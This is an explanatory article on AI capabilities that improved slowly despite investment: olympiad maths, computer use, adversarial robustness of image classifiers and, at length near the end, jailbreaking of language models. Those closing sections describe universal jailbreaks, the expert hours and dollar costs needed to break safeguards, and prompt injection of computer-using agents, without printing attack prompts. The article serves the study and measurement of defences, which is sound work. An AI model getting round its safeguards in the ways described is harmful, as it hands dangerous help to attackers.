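# AI domains that stayed slow despite concentrated developer investment

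## How gaps in AI ability usually close, and what counts as slow

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve unevenly. A weakness can persist for years while developers work on other things, but it often shrinks within a year or two once they redirect effort to it. Redirected effort means a visible shift of money, staff, computing power or data collection towards a known weakness. A few domains have improved more slowly despite this effort. Language models still give help that their developers meant to block and state falsehoods about little-known facts, and robots still fumble objects that a child can handle.

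Most of the systems discussed here are language models or were developed from them. A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. A pretrained model writes fluently and has broad knowledge, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions or finish a job.

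Developers add that tendency afterwards, in two ways. They train the model further on examples of good work, written by people or by a stronger model. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. In the version that Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, used, the model tries the same task several times and each attempt earns a reward r between 0 and 1. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt:

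A = (r − m) / s

Here m is the average reward of the group and s is its standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training pushes the model strongly towards what it did in the two successes and mildly away from what it did in the failures. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Training therefore requires a great many tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, each with a score that a machine can compute. Verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably an attempt can be checked, is a leading candidate explanation for why some domains move faster than others.

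A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks a system completes, and researchers often report a human baseline, which is how people did on the same tasks. Once the best systems score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them.

### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school pupils write full proofs for six new problems worth 42 points in total. Because the problems are new, a model cannot have memorised the solutions, which makes the contest a fairly clean test.

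In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. It needed two to three days of computation, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, while human contestants work in sessions of four and a half hours. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not enter the contest but ran its model on the problems under the contestants' rules, with two timed sessions and no internet or other tools. Only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold that year. Five of them had perfect scores, according to Dawn (2025), so the best teenagers still outscored both AI systems.

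That lead lasted twelve months. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each scored 100% in July 2026. The companies received the problems only after the pupils had sat the exam, and they had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that human help was banned during the test and that the IMO's organisers received its solutions for grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored the full 42 points.

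The methods changed between years. Google DeepMind's 2024 system wrote proofs in a formal language, in which a program can check every step. The 2025 models were general-purpose "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, and they produced proofs in ordinary prose. According to heise online's *OpenAI and Google win gold at the Math Olympics*, Google's model explored several lines of solution in parallel and had access to a curated collection of problems and solutions. Prose proofs are harder to check by machine than formal ones. Wilkins (2025), in *AIs score top marks in mathematics*, noted concerns about verifiability after the switch, and some mathematicians were wary because the companies had disclosed so little. Huawei's 2026 entry partly returned to formal methods. It was a system specialised for the contest, which translated each problem into a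 formal representation, checked its intermediate results and used algebra and geometry tools, according to 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*.

Models can also practice mathematics easily. When a problem has a numerical answer, developers need only the question and the correct number, and a program can check a model's answers thousands of times an hour. Developers had large stocks of such problems from the start, but for most other work they had to build the equivalent.

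### Operating a computer from screenshots

One ability with no such stock was using a computer as an office worker does, by looking at the screen and moving a mouse. The standard test, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has 369 tasks set in ordinary programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Each task has an instruction, a starting state for a virtual machine (a resettable simulated computer) and a script that checks the machine afterwards. One task is to copy the last two slides in a presentation, and any sequence of clicks that leaves the right file earns the point. In April 2024 people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model 12.24%. Models often clicked in the wrong place or lacked basic knowledge of the software.

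In October 2024 Anthropic released a general-purpose model that could control a computer, and described it as "at times cumbersome and error-prone". According to VentureBeat, it scored 14.9% on the OSWorld benchmark and its successor scored 28.0%. TechFinitive's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets much better at office jobs* gives 61.4% and 72.5% for two later models in the same series, the second released in February 2026. A month later OpenAI announced 75.0% for GPT-5.4, which it said was above the human baseline. By June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 85.0%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' documents. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings from 7 August, ranks a system named Intelligence-Indeed Agent first at 90.2% and gives Claude Fable 5 86.0% using the screen alone.

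These numbers are less comparable than they look, because both the benchmark and the test conditions changed. In July 2025 the benchmark's makers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about ten people working for two months on some 300 reported faults, including websites that had changed, ambiguous instructions and scripts that rejected correct work. Such repairs raise scores without any gain in ability. Xie and colleagues stopped each attempt after 15 steps, while the August 2026 result for Claude Fable 5 allowed 100. OpenAI found that one of its models rose from 64.7% to 74.0% only because a new setting kept the screenshots at full resolution. The research group Epoch AI reviewed each task and judged that about 15% need only typed commands, and that short programs can replace much of the clicking in another 30%.

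None of this could explain a rise from 12% to 90%. On the repaired version alone, the best score went from 60.76% in July 2025 to 90.2% thirteen months later. The date when models overtook people is less certain, because the human score comes from the original study and people would presumably also do better on the repaired tasks. Models may therefore have overtaken people some months after February 2026, but that would still be little more than two years after the benchmark was published.

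Early on, developers relied heavily on recordings of people at work. XLANG Lab attributed the success of the leading models in mid-2025 mainly to large collections of these human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning was harder to apply because a practice task for computer use has three parts that must fit together: an instruction, a working software environment and a scoring script. Wang and colleagues said that writing one task by hand takes hours of expert effort, so they had AI agents write the tasks instead.

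In their procedure, one agent, the Generator, reads a task and prepares two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one in the state a successful worker would leave behind. A separate agent, the Discriminator, writes the scoring script. It can see the task and both machines but not the Generator's code, because otherwise the script tends to test whether someone repeated the Generator's steps rather than whether the job is done. A third agent runs the script on both machines and sends the work back for another round until the script distinguishes the finished state from the unfinished one. The task then goes through two filters. Several language models vote on whether it is clear, feasible and hard to cheat, and a capable model attempts it to confirm that it can be solved and that the score reflects success.

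Environments were scarce too. Real websites require logins, limit traffic and can't be reset to an earlier state on command, so Wang and colleagues used the same kind of agent team to build 94 imitation web applications, and added 16 real desktop programs. These environments yielded 32,112 practice tasks. Training a large open model on about a third of them, after a warm-up on successful attempts by a Claude model, raised its score on OSWorld-Verified from 62.2% to 72.6%. Going from 10 to 80 environments helped more than extra practice in the same few programs could.

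Others soon did the same on a larger scale. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes more than 24,000 generated tasks and a method for focusing attempts on tasks at the edge of the model's current ability, where the advantage formula implies it has most to learn. In *Qwen-CUA*, the Qwen Team and XLANG Lab (2026) used about 40,000 tasks and a cloud system with access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors, enough to run tens of thousands of simulated computers at once. They also used new human recordings, including work in specialist design software that a model would be unlikely to master by trial and error. Their two models scored 86.2% and 87.6%, compared with 73.3% for the general model Qwen3.7. Much of the improvement came from the demonstrations and the earlier rounds of training, since reinforcement learning in the last round raised the score on a separate set of test tasks from 73.4% to 77.0%.

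### Three tests for a slow domain

A domain counts as slow if the gap to a stated goal stayed open for years after developers redirected effort towards it, judged on a measure held as constant as possible. Both gaps described above closed in roughly two years, so three years is a reasonable minimum for "slow", though any cutoff is a little arbitrary.

The definition requires documented investment, because a gap that nobody worked on shows only neglect. The account of Qwen-CUA is a good example of such documentation because it reports the number of tasks and processors. A company's statement that something is a priority is weaker evidence, but it is often the only evidence available because companies are selective about which spending they disclose.

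It also requires a measure that stays comparable over years. The olympiad meets this requirement well because, although the problems change, several hundred strong pupils sit the same paper each time, and their scores show roughly how hard it was. OSWorld meets it tolerably well, given the repairs.

The gap must also remain open against a goal that somebody stated, or one that follows from the use for which developers offer the system. For OSWorld, the obvious goal was the human baseline. If the goal is instead a whole afternoon of office work, the gap is still open in 2026, but that is a different goal from the original one.

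That change of question is easy to miss when researchers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) introduced 108 new tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the old ones. New messages arrive while the agent is working, and some tasks cannot be finished without asking a simulated user for missing information. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the repaired version of the original benchmark but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. Anyone who followed only the headline score would wrongly conclude that AI had become much worse at using computers that summer. Claude Opus 5's score fell less, from 83.4% to 75.7%, on *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), another successor, whose tasks average nine dependent steps.

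Scoring rules can also make progress look faster than it is. On OSWorld 2.0, the same run of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% when partly finished tasks earned credit. The 72.6% that OpenAI later published for GPT-6 Astra also includes partial credit, so comparing it with the 20.6% for full completion would greatly exaggerate the progress. On full completion, the ranking site Steel.dev lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, with a warning that Anthropic had modified tasks and grading for that run. Even with that caveat, scores on the harder test seem to be rising as they did on the old one. The same happened in mathematics. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 27.1% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. Later that year, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

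The other mistake is to set the goal near perfection. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, such as a wrong answer in the scoring script. A system that did everything right could therefore lose points, so scores near 100% are a poor measure of further gains in computer skill. Rare failures also take a long time to remove in almost any technology, so a goal of zero failures would make almost every domain count as slow.

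Some situations, though, do require near-perfect performance. Attackers can hijack computer-using models by hiding instructions in a web page or a message on the screen. Qwen-CUA's training cut the success rate of such attacks on one test from 36.6% to 16.4%. The share of attacks that failed therefore rose from about 63% to 84%, which would be good progress for an ordinary skill. But an attacker can keep trying and reuse whatever works, so what matters is worst-case performance, on the hardest input an opponent can find. An average over a fixed list of attacks may reveal little about that. A demanding goal is fair when users or opponents impose it, but not when an observer picks it afterwards to keep a gap open.

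"Slow" also describes past years. A gloomy forecast based on the March 2026 FrontierMath score would have been wrong by the end of that year. A domain can pass all three tests for the decade up to 2025 and start moving quickly in 2026, in which case the label would still be true of that decade but would be a poor predictor of progress in 2027.

### The domains that qualify

Developers trying to make models resist jailbreaks face an opponent. A safeguard is any measure a developer puts around a model to stop harmful use, such as training it to refuse, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give the blocked help anyway. Developers have announced jailbreak resistance as a goal, employed teams to work on it and invited outsiders to test the result. Attack methods change too fast for a fixed list of jailbreaks to remain a good test for long, so the steadier measure is whether skilled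 people can still find a way through, and how much work it takes them. Jailbreaks lack a long research record, but an older problem with image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, has one. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier give a wrong answer. They have worked on defences since then, using tests that fix in advance how much of the picture an attacker may alter.

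Models give false answers about obscure facts even when no opponent is trying to cause them. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and an obscure fact is one that appears rarely in training text and cannot be worked out from other facts. Developers name hallucination as a target in release after release. OpenAI, for instance, reported that individual claims by GPT-5.4 were 33% less likely to be false than those by GPT-5.2, in conversations where users had flagged errors. Short questions with known answers are a fairly stable measure, and progress on them has been uneven from one model to the next. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the release of Claude Opus 5 in the summer of 2026, rates that model as more prone to hallucination than Claude Fable 5 and weaker at recalling facts. One difficulty is that a model can avoid false answers by declining to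 answer, so a lower error rate does not necessarily mean that it knows more.

Dexterous handling of objects by robots easily meets the tests for investment and for an open goal. Companies have spent heavily on machines and on teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely, often to record movements for training. Their stated goal is robots that work reliably in homes and factories they have never been in before. The domain is weakest on comparable measurement, because a laboratory usually tests its own robot on its own objects in its own rooms, and a success rate from one laboratory seldom carries over to another. Among the cases considered, general-purpose models changed robot handling the most in 2026, so any description of it as slow needs a date.

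## Image classifiers that small changes can fool, 2013 to 2026

Image classifiers have the longest record of work on worst-case performance. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier misclassify a picture. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example.

A computer stores a colour picture x as a list of d numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, contains small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 points wide and 32 high and has three colours, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. If y is the correct label and c(x) is the label the classifier gives, then x′ is an adversarial example of x when

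|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and c(x′) ≠ y

For CIFAR-10, the limit ε (epsilon) is usually 8/255, which means no brightness value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Testing every defence under the same limit makes scores comparable over the years. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still labels correctly while testing software searches for the worst permitted change to each one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of defences, includes an undefended classifier that labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0%.

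### Training against the worst case

The most successful remedy is adversarial training. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014, and Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2017. Ordinary training adjusts the network's internal numbers, together written θ (theta), to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training has a harder goal:

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted x′ of loss(θ, x′, y) ]

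The training program does the inner part first, searching for the permitted change to each training picture that makes the loss as high as possible. It then adjusts θ to lower the loss on that worst version. The adjusted network has new weak points, so the program keeps alternating between searching and adjusting until training ends. Finding the true worst change would take far too long, so the program approximates it in a few small steps. With the usual ten steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

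### The 2018 review of defences

Other researchers cleaned up each picture before classifying it, added randomness, or changed how the network represents brightness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine papers reported results against an opponent with full knowledge of the classifier.

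Seven of the nine relied on what the review called obfuscated gradients. Testing software uses a gradient to work out which way to move each number to make the classifier more wrong. These defences blocked or scrambled that calculation, sometimes by accident, so the software found few adversarial examples though many existed. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner corrected the tests, six of the seven defences failed completely and the seventh failed partly. One defence, combined with adversarial training, had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, but the true figure was at most 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieved alone.

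The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. Under attack, Madry's classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the other classified 15% correctly at about half the usual ε. The review's count excludes two defences with mathematical proofs and one that addressed only attackers without inside knowledge of the classifier.

A program can check an adversarial example as easily as the answer to a mathematics problem. One such example proves that a defence can fail, but a search that finds none does not prove that the defence works, because the search may have been poor. Researchers could therefore build on wrong results, and this problem continued after 2018. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) traced another defence's untrustworthy results to the same kind of fault.

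### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench was a response to this problem. Its maintainers run the same set of four attacks, AutoAttack, on every defence. They generally exclude defences that use randomness, block gradients or run an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because these often hinder the tests without making the classifier more robust. If someone finds a stronger test for a defence, they use the lower score. One entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% this way, according to an early 2024 copy of the ranking that Carlini used in *Initial Query* as a test question for a language model.

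The table gives the best result among each year's new defences at ε = 8/255. The figures up to 2023 come from that copy, and those for 2024 come from the ranking itself.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Same model's ordinary accuracy | Extra training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | No |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Yes |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Yes |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Yes |
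| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% | Yes |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | Yes, 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | Yes, about 300 million synthetic |
| 2025–26 | no new entry | – | – |

The 2018 entry is Madry's method, which scores a few points lower here than in the review because AutoAttack is a stronger test. The best score rose by 15 points in the following year and by only 14 over the next five. Scores on the OSWorld computer-use test rose far more in about two years. Progress was also slow on harder datasets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best robust accuracy of 44.78% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels instead of ten, and 62.12% on the larger photographs of ImageNet, where ε is only 4/255.

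Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024. A month earlier, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% model first on CIFAR-10. Bunzel instead ranks MeanSparse, another 2024 defence, first with 75.28%, using only AutoAttack scores. MeanSparse is second in RobustBench with 73.10%, probably because a stronger test lowered its score.

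Two years without a new record might mean that the problem had become harder or that researchers had moved on. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift in the field towards language models, so the second explanation probably accounts for much of the gap. The slow progress between 2019 and 2024, when many groups were competing, is better evidence of difficulty than the lack of new records afterwards.

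Human performance is a fairer goal than 100%, because people make mistakes on these pictures too. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, on which their best classifier had failed under attack, and asked three members of their team to label them. The three got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every picture the classifier got right, human accuracy is 90.46%. This estimate is rough because it rests on three people and on pictures altered to fool the classifier rather than people.

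Some of the human errors were faults in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the pictures no longer showed their original subject recognisably. In about four in ten of those, the change had led the classifier and most of the human labellers to the same wrong answer. Leaving out all 727 raises the classifier's score to 79.49% and people's to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. In 2018 the gap was about 46 points, measured against the same human score of 90.46% on the full set. Researchers closed nearly two thirds of it in six years, though *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique, describes the field as "at an impasse".

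### A shortage of examples

One account of the slowness is that a classifier needs many more examples to withstand an opponent than to do well on ordinary pictures. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. To produce an example, take a hidden pattern θ* of d numbers, multiply it by y and add random noise:

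x = y·θ* + noise

Each number in the pattern has a typical size of about 1, while the noise can be several times larger. For ordinary accuracy, one labelled example is enough. The learner keeps it as a template and compares new examples with it. Each of the d numbers is an unreliable clue, but over thousands of clues the errors mostly cancel out. An opponent can shift every number slightly in the harmful direction, and those shifts add up instead of cancelling. The learner then needs a cleaner template, which it gets by averaging more examples. The number it needs, n, grows roughly as

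n ≈ C · ε² · √d

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method, however clever, can do much better. With far fewer examples, accuracy under attack is close to a coin toss.

For pictures the size of CIFAR-10's, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55, so at a fixed ε, robust learning needs roughly 55 times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to constant factors. To see why, suppose every number in the pattern is +1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7, and ε is 0.25, about a fifteenth of that standard deviation. The learner multiplies each number in a new example by the matching number in its template and adds up the results. A positive total means class +1.

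The total averages 3,072 for an example of that class. With a template made from one example, the total varies by about 820 either way, so mistakes are extremely rare when the opponent changes nothing. But the opponent can subtract about 2,360, and the classifier then gets roughly one example in five wrong. With a template averaged from 55 examples, the opponent can subtract only about 775, and almost no errors remain.

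Photographs are much more complicated than a pattern plus noise, so 55 is not a forecast for CIFAR-10, but the experiments suggest the same conclusion. Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network had enough capacity to learn to withstand attacks on nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training pictures, but its robust accuracy on new pictures was only 47%. On a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

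Handwritten digits are an exception. The images are almost entirely black and white, so rounding each pixel to black or white removes small changes, and networks reached about 90% robust accuracy on them. The need for extra examples therefore depends on the kind of data as well as on whether there is an opponent.

The later ranking supports this account, since every yearly leader from 2019 onwards used extra training pictures. The best score in Carlini's copy among entries that used none is 58.09%. The leading networks also tended to be larger, so the extra pictures may not explain the whole difference.

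### The limits of scale

If missing data were the only obstacle, image generators should have removed it, because they can produce new training pictures in almost any quantity. Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far this goes. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable numbers on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality it reduces to

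L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss on a measure that combines attacked and ordinary pictures, N is the size of the network and D is the number of training pictures. The remaining constants come from fitting the formula to the experiments. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but each further reduction takes a larger increase in N or D than the last. The term E does not shrink, so it sets a minimum loss and therefore a maximum accuracy. Under the formula, that maximum is near 90%, close to the estimate for humans.

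Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human-level robustness by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record-setting model needed a little over 10²¹ operations, so reaching human level would take up to a billion times as many.

That figure is extrapolated far beyond any experiment, from one family of networks and one collection of small pictures. It also assumes that training methods stay the same, but in the same study, a better balance between network size and data matched the previous record with 20% less computation. The estimate is good evidence that scaling up existing methods would not have closed the gap, but it can't rule out that a better method could have.

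### Research effort and product investment

Croce and colleagues count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, which easily meets the requirement for concentrated effort, but much of the work was academic. RobustBench's maintainers come mainly from universities, and the team with the top score works at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Company researchers also took part, including one of Schmidt's co-authors at Google Brain, but publications and rankings don't show that any company spent a large product budget on this goal. The case is therefore better evidence about concentrated research than about product investment.

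Companies also had a reason not to adopt robust classifiers, which make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels 6.3% of them, while the best ordinary classifier mislabels 0.5%. Part of that difference comes from network design. Bunzel found that robust models trailed the best ordinary classifier by 12 points on average, but trailed networks of the same or a similar design by 7.6. Even 7.6 points is a large loss of accuracy for a product whose users mostly upload unaltered pictures.

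The protection from adversarial training is also narrow. In one RobustBench demonstration with heavy simulated fog, an undefended classifier scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that researchers concentrated too much on the model, when a deployed system can rely on several layers of protection. A company might therefore secure its product without reaching a high score on CIFAR-10. Rando and colleagues still consider small changes to images an easier problem than attacks on chat models, because people who attack chat models face no limit comparable to ε.

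## Jailbreaks: what was spent and what a break now costs

Researchers who measure the work needed to get past a model's safeguards mostly focus on universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. One toxic answer does limited harm, but someone planning an attack needs accurate answers to many questions in a row.

Breaking the best-defended models took much more work after 2024, as developers spent more. But skilled testers were still finding universal jailbreaks in the summer of 2026.

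### What developers spent

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a document on its abilities, risks and testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an unusually concrete measure of effort, reporting that the company used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The A100 is a widely used AI chip, and a thousand of them would take 29 days to do that much work. If each chip performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total is around 2.5 × 10²³ operations, something like 200 times what Bartoldson and colleagues needed for their record CIFAR-10 classifier. The figure covers only the search for weaknesses in one family of models, and leaves out the work of building and running the safeguards.

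People at four private red-teaming organisations also searched for jailbreaks, starting on 3 June 2026 and continuing for more than a month. Such organisations attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its faults. OpenAI gave them live feedback from its safeguards, which an ordinary attacker would not have.

For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 200,000 GPU hours for one measured part of the automated search. That count covers only the model under attack, not the models attacking it, so comparing it with the earlier figure can't show whether spending rose or fell. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, and used the time to strengthen protections against hackers and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Only some of the delay therefore went toward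 jailbreak resistance.

Some developers also pay outsiders bounties for reporting jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report one. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, excluded jailbreaks from any reporting programmes they had. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

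Researchers must sign a confidentiality agreement to join either bounty, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Outsiders therefore can't count how many jailbreaks the bounties have found, and a lack of public reports about a model is only weak evidence that nobody has broken it.

Stronger safeguards also inconvenience users. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. It accepted that they would also hinder some harmless work, and let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

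### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, summarises two years of its tests in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the safeguard tests, its experts work with leading AI companies and pose as attackers. They look for universal jailbreaks that make a model give forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would.

The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute attributes this roughly 40-fold increase to extra layers of safeguards and to companies finding and repairing universal jailbreaks faster.

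Two systems are a small sample, and the institute does not name them. If different companies made them, some of the increase may reflect differences between the companies rather than progress over time. The two figures also measure somewhat different work, since applying a known attack is quicker than inventing one. The earlier system might have taken longer to break if nobody had published its weakness.

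The hours may, however, understate how much the defences have improved. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the attackers had developed more sophisticated methods each time the defenders made progress. If better attackers still need more time, the defences must be much stronger. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". The hours also measure expert time, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

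The improvement was very uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different companies, finding one for biological misuse took from about 30 minutes to five hours. The institute saw much less progress on models that anyone can download, because users can easily train away the refusals and switch off any filters.

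This unevenness helps explain why public accounts of jailbreaking contradict each other. A developer may truthfully report that its model resists biological misuse, while someone on social media gets the same model to produce another kind of forbidden text within minutes. Developers have concentrated on biological weapons and hacking, so results from those two domains show safeguards near their best.

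The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. In December 2025 Davies thought developers were still "a long way from cracking it" against determined opponents. Seven hours would probably discourage someone acting on impulse, but it is only a day's work for an organised group with the right skills. The developer of a hosted model can repair a weakness once it learns of it, which forces the attacker to start again, but nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

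### The price of a break in July 2026

The hours needed to break a model depend on the expert, which makes it hard to compare companies by that measure. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, therefore ran the same attacks on models from four companies and estimated the dollar cost of a break.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Outside specialists reviewed half of them, which were technical requests that would be hard to pass off as innocent. The other half were less technical and openly harmful. Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost all requests in chemistry and explosives, the two domains where the specialists had disagreed most.

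The team prepared 1,500 attacks based largely on publicly known techniques. A program generated 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer selected the other 500. To save money, the team first tried each attack on a small sample of requests and used the full set only for attacks that passed. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that it complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful detail. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

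| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The differences between companies are too large for most objections to the method to explain. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports an estimated cost of $24 to break that model for hacking alone. Newer models were not always harder to break. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

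The dollar figures estimate the cost of running FAR.AI's tools until a random attack works. They are not market prices, and an attacker without similar tools would first have to build them.

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, and the reason is statistical. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 possible attacks were universal jailbreaks. A random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty:

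(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so even that low rate would mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make a number that high less likely, but they can't rule out a smaller one.

Grading errors probably made every model look somewhat safer than it was. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers and compared their labels with the automated grades. The automated graders wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If they missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack that always worked would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. One that worked 90% of the time would score about 69% and would not count as universal. In biology the graders missed 33% of real successes, so a count of zero there is especially weak evidence.

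The choice of attacks matters more. Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, which do not change in response to the model's behaviour. They left out adaptive attacks as too expensive to run at this scale, though they noted that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They also tested only chat, not agents that use software tools over many steps. The $14,000 bound therefore applies only to fixed attacks in chat and does not show what a break would cost a skilled attacker who adapts.

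FAR.AI's tests also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, an older model. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the UK institute's experts found one that produced forbidden answers to every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. It also worked over several turns when the model was acting as an agent. A model can evidently withstand all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks and still have a jailbreak that works on a whole domain.

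### Breaks in the best-defended models

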